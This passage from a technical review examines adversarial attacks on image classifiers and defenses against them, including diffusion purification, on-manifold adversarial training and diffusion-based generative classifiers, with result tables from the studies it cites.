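For most of the process, the attacker also adds a gradient from the target classifier, as AdvDiff does. The classifier wasn't trained on noisy images, so the attacker gives it an estimate of the finished image. The attacker averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies to discourage faint pixel perturbations, which often fail after cropping or rotation. During part of the process, the attacker repeatedly adds noise back and removes it, which helps the model recover from steps that would otherwise spoil the image.

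Collins and colleagues chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the one whose name is closest in meaning according to CLIP. They generated 2,000 images for each version of the attack.

### The same images after DiffPure

They then passed the images through DiffPure. The attacker had used gradients from one network, a ResNet-50, and had not optimised the images against the purifier. The table gives the share of images that the ResNet-50 mislabelled and the average share for eight other ImageNet classifiers.

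| Images | ResNet-50, no purifier | ResNet-50, DiffPure | Other eight, no purifier | Other eight, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.3% | – | 5.7% | – |
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| Recolouring (NCF) | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random class | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
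| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

DiffPure removed nearly all the effect of PGD. The target network still mislabelled 21.9% of the purified images, but the other eight networks, which PGD had barely affected, mislabelled 22.4%. Most of these errors must therefore come from the purifier rather than from attacks that survived it. Collins and colleagues give no error rate for clean photographs after DiffPure, but it was probably around 20% in this test.

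The content-based attacks did much better than that baseline. Averaged over all nine networks, ACA's success rate rose from 52.9% to 57.3% after purification, while NatADiff's rate with a similar class fell from 68.2% to 60.5%. Purification also made the recoloured photographs much harder for the other eight networks to classify. Collins and colleagues suggest that odd colours put an image in a region where the diffusion model had little training data, so the model fails to rebuild it.

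DiffPure mostly removed the part of each attack that was specific to the ResNet-50. Before purification, NatADiff with a similar class fooled that network 35 percentage points more often than the other eight networks. Afterwards, the gap was 12 points. For ACA, it shrank from 29 points to 4. The errors shared by the networks mostly survived, as we would expect if they came from the content of the images and not from a perturbation.

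However, the 20% baseline is too low for generated images. AdvDiff's guidance acted only during the last fifth of the denoising in this experiment, and Collins and colleagues say that it had the effect of a small perturbation. Such perturbations rarely fool other networks, yet the other eight networks still mislabelled 31.4% of the images. Most of the mislabelled images were probably ones that Stable Diffusion would have generated anyway and that do not match ImageNet's definition of the class. After DiffPure, the mislabelling rate was about 35%, which is a fairer baseline for NatADiff. NatADiff's average of 60.5% and its 52.1% for a random class are about 25 and 17 points higher, respectively.

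### How many of these images keep their label?

Collins and colleagues warn that if μ is too large, the image may show both objects or only the wrong one, so NatADiff can succeed even though the classifier has made no real error. Neither the success rate nor the automatic quality scores reveal the problem. As μ rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the average success rate rose from 56.8% to 69.5%, and two of the three quality scores improved.

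To check their choice of μ = 0.2, they showed 60 images to each of 22 people. The participants saw the intended class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% of the time and neither 2% of the time. The study covered only 148 easily recognised classes, while the success rates cover all 1,000. When the attacker picks a similar class, the two classes may be closely related dog breeds. Most people could not say which breed a picture shows, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake.

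Image quality dropped sharply when the attacker built images against a large vision transformer using random wrong classes as targets, and Collins and colleagues say the artifacts inflated the success rate. The DiffPure test used only images built against the ResNet-50, where this problem was less severe.

Even if all these images kept their label, they might not lie on the data manifold. In plots of the ResNet-50's internal features, they form separate clusters between the real images of the two classes. The test is therefore good evidence that many unrestricted adversarial examples survive DiffPure, but weaker evidence about on-manifold ones. It may also understate what an attacker could do, since nobody tuned the images to survive purification.

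### Purifiers built for other kinds of attack

The blur-based purifier of Dai and colleagues aims to resist unrestricted attacks as well as pixel attacks. Dai had also led the work on AdvDiff. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled 42.2% of AdvDiff's images after this purifier had processed them, compared with 24.8% after DiffPure and at most 26.7% after three other diffusion purifiers. Extra training raised the 42.2% to 43.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 37.7%, compared with 21.6% for DiffPure.

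This is a clear improvement, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation. They attribute the weakness of earlier purifiers to AdvDiff's use of the same kind of diffusion model to generate its images. Such a model is unlikely to change an image that it could have generated. Their super-resolution model was trained on a different task, so its learned manifold probably differs from the attacker's. An attacker could respond by generating images with a super-resolution model too.

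DiffPure did much worse here than in the NatADiff study, where the ResNet-50 mislabelled only 35% of the purified images made with AdvDiff's guidance. The late, weak guidance in that study probably explains most of the difference, because it left small perturbations that DiffPure could remove.

Under another attack, which edits real photographs but keeps them close to the originals, accuracy was 65.5% with the blur-based purifier and 59.2% with DiffPure. On clean photographs, the accuracies were 75.3% and 68.2%, a similar gap, so each purifier lost nine or ten points to the attack.

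The new purifier's robustness to pixel attacks is also less certain than its results suggest. It kept 66.9% accuracy on ImageNet against PGD with EOT at ε = 4/255, but Dai and colleagues computed gradients only through the super-resolution model. Their blur code blocks gradients, which they describe as part of the protection. An attacker can easily get round this, because the blur averages neighbouring pixels, a linear operation with a simple, exact gradient. Until someone runs that attack, we can't rule out that the 66.9% partly reflects obfuscated gradients.

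Blur, stickers and distortion are a different challenge, because these changes can be large without making an image look unnatural. NAPPure, the purifier of Nan and colleagues, searches for both the clean image x and the settings e of the change that turned it into the attacked image x̂. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- a diffusion model's estimate of how unnatural x is;
- a penalty on the size of the change e;
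- the squared distance between x̂ and the image that results from applying e to x.

The last term stops the purifier from replacing the input with an unrelated natural image. Nan and colleagues tested NAPPure on 512 road signs and 512 CIFAR-10 images. On the road signs, the accuracies under attack were:

| Attack | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure, type of change unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
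| Patch over the centre | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Distortion | 21.9% | 51.4% | 37.4% |
| Pixel perturbation | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

NAPPure's advantage comes largely from having the type of change specified in advance. When the purifier had to account for all four types, its lead shrank. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, it was only slightly more accurate than DiffPure (25.4% compared with 23.1%). Nan and colleagues also tuned the weights of the three terms on adversarial examples.

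The purifier takes 500 optimisation steps for each image, which makes the white-box attack harder. Similarly long searches led the first evaluations of Defense-GAN to overestimate its robustness, so a stronger attack could lower these accuracies. The approach does not work on images that an attacker generates from scratch, because they have no clean original to recover.

### Does a more realistic output help?

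*Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), gives another reason to think that purification could work better. They compress each image with a neural network, decompress it and classify the result. Compression removes detail, and a realistic model generates plausible detail in its place, such as the texture of leaves. A model is realistic if its outputs as a group resemble natural images, even if individual outputs don't match their originals. These models are much faster than diffusion purifiers, which makes thorough attacks practical.

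One of the models has a setting for realism, so Räber and colleagues could compare two versions of the same defense. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with white-box PGD and varied the number of steps. The accuracies were:

| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
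| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The realistic version was more accurate in every test. Part of its lead existed without an attack, but it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. At ε = 4/255 and 400 steps, it kept 31%, compared with 17% for the less realistic version.

Most of the study's other results use only ten attack steps, which is too few to measure robustness. At ε = 8/255, the realistic version's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 6.5% as the number of steps grew, and was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. Räber and colleagues also compared the realistic version with DiffPure at ε = 4/255 and found similar accuracies, 35.9% and 38.7%, but again with a ten-step attack. In a small test, they reduced another diffusion purifier to about 20% accuracy at ε = 8/255.

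They argue that realism does not work by hiding gradients. They plotted the loss around attacked images and found the surface about equally rough for both versions, so hidden gradients probably do not explain the difference between them. But both surfaces were about six times as rough as the surface for the classifier alone, so the attacks may still have missed errors in both versions.

A white-box attack can make a defense look much more robust than it is. Another compression model kept 79% accuracy at ε = 8/255 against PGD using the model's own gradients. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

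They suggest that a perfectly realistic model would project inputs onto the natural images and so eliminate adversarial perturbations. This restates the off-manifold hypothesis and overlooks natural images that the classifier gets wrong. When they put the realistic model in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of all of them.

All the attacks in the study limited the change to each pixel, so they did not directly test images that were natural from the start. But Räber and colleagues noticed that attacks on the realistic models changed the invented details while the output still looked realistic to people. If those outputs kept their true class, the classifier was misclassifying natural-looking images, and making the outputs more realistic would not fix that.

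## Can training on the manifold remove what projection leaves?

Projection cannot correct a fixed classifier's errors on the manifold, but retraining the classifier can. In the worked example in the plane, adding a few training points between 0 and 0.1 would move the boundary back to its true position at 0, leaving the error set E empty. The weight of 10 on x₂ would not change, so an attacker could still fool the classifier by moving an input about 0.1 off the axis.

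If retraining lowers a classifier's error rate, it also lowers the minimum share of images that have an on-manifold error within the attacker's reach, according to the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. When the attacker's budget equals the generator's smoothness constant, that minimum is about 26% at an error rate of 5%, about 9% at 1% and about 2% at 0.1%. A real classifier may do much worse, because the theorem assumes the errors are placed as well as possible. Training therefore has to make errors rarer and also keep them away from other images.

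### Training against pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues turned their latent-pair attack into a training method, the Robust Manifold Defense. It chooses the classifier's weights to minimise

μ · max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · (average loss on the training images),

where the maximum covers all pairs of codes with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε. Here L measures how much the two outputs differ, η is the distance within which the generator can reproduce natural images, and μ balances the two goals. The maximum is the latent-pair attack itself, and training changes the classifier so that it treats the two images in such a pair alike.

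A latent code has far fewer coordinates than an image, so the inner search is easier and finds stronger attacks to train on. The search also isn't limited to the training images. Jalal and colleagues noticed that an ordinary adversarially trained network reached 100% accuracy under attack on its MNIST training digits but levelled off at about 90% on test digits. The network could learn nothing more from attacks on the training digits, but pairs of generated digits could still fool it. Searching for pairs among all possible pixel patterns would mostly produce images of static.

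They argue, by the triangle inequality, that a classifier with no such pairs has no adversarial examples near natural images either. The argument holds if images are projected before classification, because the classifier then receives only images from the range of G. It fails if the classifier receives raw images. In the plane, for example, sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) is correct everywhere on the x₁-axis but often wrong just off it, and checking pairs of points on the axis would not detect those errors.

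Jalal and colleagues combined the pairs with ordinary adversarial training. They started from an MNIST network trained on PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then alternated one small gradient step on 50 pairs with five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, repeating this cycle about ten times. The table gives accuracy on real test digits under a 40-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images.

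| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

An attack with 100 steps changed these figures by less than one point. The gain is large, but how much of it comes from the manifold is unclear. The training used only about 500 pairs, and Jalal and colleagues' explanation is that the pairs move the classifier out of a poor solution, after which ordinary adversarial training finds a better one. The comparison doesn't include a network that got the extra training without the pairs. Oddly, this classifier also lost only one point when the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, while the other two lost 14 and 22. It may be that robust, or its gradients may have made PGD less effective.

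PGD can leave the manifold, so these results don't measure how many on-manifold errors remained. The CelebA experiment comes closer to measuring this, although its test used only generated faces. Training cut the share of valid pairs that received two different labels from 57% to 22%, and the classifier's confidence changed much less within a pair.

Jalal and colleagues name the generator as the main limitation. A poor generator needs a large η, so the two images in a training pair may show different things. Training on such pairs makes the classifier too cautious, which can reduce its robustness on real images. Even with a reasonable generator, training on too many pairs made the MNIST classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance.

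### Photographs moved onto a generator's range

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a dataset of realistic images whose manifold they knew. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. StyleGAN first converts its latent code into a style code w, and a second network g turns the style code into an image. For each photograph x, including 7,200 test photographs, they searched for the w that minimises

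LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁,

where the second term adds up the absolute pixel differences. They then replaced the photograph with its reconstruction g(w) and kept the label. Lin and colleagues used an extended space of style codes because photographs are easier to reproduce there. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on the learned manifold, with a known code. The original photographs may still lie off it.

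They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the reconstructions. The pixel attack could change each colour value by 4/255, and the latent attack could change each entry of the style code by 0.02. Their own method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two worst-case losses:

max L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max L(f(g(w + λ)), y),

where δ is the change to the pixels, λ is the change to the code and y is the true label. These are the accuracies on reconstructed test images:

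| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Latent training and pixel training each protected mainly against their own kind of attack. Latent training also raised accuracy on unattacked images, as it had for Stutz and colleagues on simpler images, while pixel training lowered it slightly. Combining them kept most of both benefits. Xiao and colleagues report almost the same numbers for ImageNet and adopted this study's settings, so their ImageNet results also apply to reconstructions and are not independent confirmation.

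Latent training did not come close to removing the on-manifold errors. Even the best classifier lost about two thirds of its accuracy under the latent attack, falling to 27.5%, and a perfect projection onto StyleGAN's range could not raise that figure. Some of the remaining errors may come from images whose true class changed, because Lin and colleagues relied on the small latent budget to preserve the labels and did not ask people to check them.

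Results on other datasets depend heavily on the images. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, latent training nearly solved the problem for MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under the latent attack only from 3.4% to 26.7%. Training on both attacks raised it to 28.5%. Their generated CIFAR-10 images were blurry, which could explain part of the difference.

### Which gains carry over to photographs?

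Lin and colleagues also tested their networks against attacks that none of them had trained on, first on the reconstructions and then on the original photographs. Some of these attacks add fog or snow. "Elastic" warps the image, "Gabor" adds a striped texture, and "JPEG" alters the image through its compressed form. The table compares training on pixel attacks alone with training on both pixel and on-manifold attacks.

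| Unseen attack | Pixel training, reconstructions | Both, reconstructions | Pixel training, photographs | Both, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8% | 31.8% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 51.2% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Elastic | 50.3% | 56.1% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Gabor | 50.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| JPEG | 10.2% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| ℓ2 | 42.0% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 48.4% |

Most of the gains carried over. On unattacked photographs, the network trained on both attacks was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% after pixel training and 67.2% after standard training. Against the ordinary pixel attack, it was slightly less accurate than the pixel-trained network, at 34.6% compared with 37.3%. The adversarially trained networks' results against an ℓ1 attack are identical to the last digit on reconstructions and photographs, which looks like a copying error.

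When Lin and colleagues built the combination on TRADES instead, the results on reconstructions were more mixed. Accuracy under the latent attack rose from 8.9% to 26.8%, but accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 46.1% to 42.6%, and two of the six unseen attacks reduced accuracy slightly more than before.

The paper reports no latent attack on the photographs. Such an attack changes a style code, so it has to start from an image that StyleGAN can produce. The evidence that training reduces on-manifold errors therefore comes only from StyleGAN reconstructions, while the protection against fog, warping and ℓ2 changes extends to real photographs.

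Robust training now commonly uses generative models in a simpler way. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the leading method, which adds millions of diffusion-generated images to the training set and then runs ordinary adversarial training. They used up to 50 million such images for CIFAR-10. This method shows the classifier much more of the learned manifold but doesn't search for errors on it. They improved the method by also training the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's, which raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under pixel attacks.

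*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows the benefits and limits of generated training data on real CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with images from one diffusion model had 88.9% accuracy on clean images and 63.3% under attack at ε = 8/255. A network trained with images from a newer model had 93.4% and 70.9%. Fewer errors on clean images mean fewer on-manifold errors, at least among typical images. But both networks had less than 5% accuracy under an attack that slightly warps the image.

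### Letting the generative model classify

A purifier can repair on-manifold errors only if it can tell the classes apart itself. Generative classifiers do this openly and have no separate f. A model learns the density p(x | y) of the images in each class y, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′),

with the sum over all classes y′. If the classes are equally common, the prediction is the class under which the image is most probable. With exact densities, this classifier would be wrong only about images that are truly ambiguous.

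Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, prove by counterexample that almost exact densities are not enough. To illustrate their counterexample with made-up numbers, suppose that in 1,000 dimensions, points of class A nearly always lie in a thin shell at a distance between 1 and 1.05 from the origin, and one in a million lies in the ball inside it. Points of class B nearly always lie at a distance between 2 and 3, and one in a trillion lies in the same ball. A point in the ball is therefore a million times more likely to belong to class A than to class B.

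Suppose the model has B exactly right but spreads A evenly over the combined volume of the ball and the shell. The shell has about 10²¹ times the volume of the ball, so the model puts practically none of A in the ball and labels every point there B. Nearly half of all data points are A points in the shell, and an attacker can move any of them into the ball with a shift of 0.05 or less. The model assigns the new point a higher likelihood than the original, so a check for unlikely inputs would not catch it. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about 0.00002. As on the concentric spheres, a region can contain too few data points to affect the average much and still be close to a large share of the data.

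Their experiments with generative classifiers based on Glow showed a similar contrast between digits and photographs. Each classifier had a threshold that rejected images of low likelihood. One attack starts from an image of another class and gradually moves it towards the target image while the classifier still gives it the wrong label. On MNIST, the attack never got past both the classifier and the threshold within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, whereas on CIFAR-10 it always did within 0.13.

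Fetaya and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to shortens its description by at most 3.3 bits, out of the thousands needed for the whole image. A model can therefore reach an excellent likelihood while nearly ignoring the class. Trained for likelihood alone, their CIFAR-10 model classified only 57% of images correctly, and adding a classification loss raised this to about 84%. The class densities also overlapped. They blended 1,179 pairs of photographs from different classes, and every blend passed the threshold. The same happened when they put MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, although the classifier still identified about 98% of those digits correctly. The likelihood seems to depend so heavily on background detail that the class has little effect.

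*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) used a close relative of diffusion models. The model no longer gave blended images high likelihoods, and it classified CIFAR-10 well, but it still failed under attack.

### Diffusion classifiers under attack

A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, uses a class-conditional diffusion model to predict that noise for each class, and picks the class with the smallest average error over many noise levels. It uses this error in place of the likelihood, which is hard to compute with a diffusion model.

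Chen, Dong and colleagues first derived the best possible diffusion classifier for a given set of images. It kept 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the set it was derived for included the test images as well as the training images, so it had in effect stored each test image with its correct label. The classifier compares an input with the stored images, and an attacked test image is still closest to its own original. We therefore can't infer from this result how it would classify new images.

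With a real diffusion model, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 35.9%. Their full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first takes five steps that move the image towards higher likelihood, changing no colour value by more than 8/255. It is a purifier followed by a generative classifier, and Chen and colleagues compared it with other defenses on 512 test images:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Slight warping |
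|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated data | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Purifying steps with an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

At the ℓ∞ budget, most of the protection seems to come from the purifying steps, since an ordinary classifier placed after them reached nearly the same accuracy. It is doubtful that diffusion classifiers make fewer on-manifold errors. On clean test images, the simplest check, the full method was wrong about 10% of the time, more often than the adversarially trained network.

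One of their attacks comes fairly close to an on-manifold test. It searches for small pixel changes that cause an error but keep the image likely under the diffusion model, so that the purifying steps will not alter it. The classifier's accuracy was 77.5%, slightly higher than under the standard attack. But the search was probably weaker than the standard attack's, because it included a version with no weight on likelihood, which should have been about as strong as the standard attack on its own.

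The main evaluation used BPDA, because exact gradients through all five purifying steps needed too much memory. With a single step, accuracy was 69.5% under exact gradients and 69.9% under BPDA, which is reassuring but does not settle the five-step case. Each purifying step also picks a noise level at random, but Chen and colleagues found that the gradients vary little from run to run, and far less than DiffPure's. Caution still seems sensible, because Yuezhang and Wei cut a diffusion purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% to 23.7% just by fixing its random choices.

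The firmest evidence comes from a proof. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adapts the diffusion classifier to noisy images and proves it robust on over 80% of CIFAR-10 images for ℓ2 changes below 0.25, and on over 70% for changes below 0.5. For these images, the proof also rules out on-manifold errors within those distances. However, the distances are small compared with the ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

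Other ways of using generative models for classification have not shown the same robustness. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) put a small classifier on top of a diffusion model's internal features and reported good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that this classifier's accuracy dropped substantially once the attack averaged over the random noise. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) built a classifier from an autoregressive image model, which predicts an image from coarse to fine as a sequence of discrete tokens. This classifier was less robust to shifts in the data than others had reported diffusion classifiers to be. A barely visible change to one image altered 69% of its tokens, which changed the likelihood.

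As of early 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed adversarial robustness as a strength of diffusion classifiers and cited no attack that breaks them. But few people have the compute to attempt one on larger datasets. A common procedure for classifying an image makes 25 noise predictions for every class, then 250 for each of the five most likely classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is about 26,000 passes through the model for one image, and a gradient attack would have to repeat them at every step.
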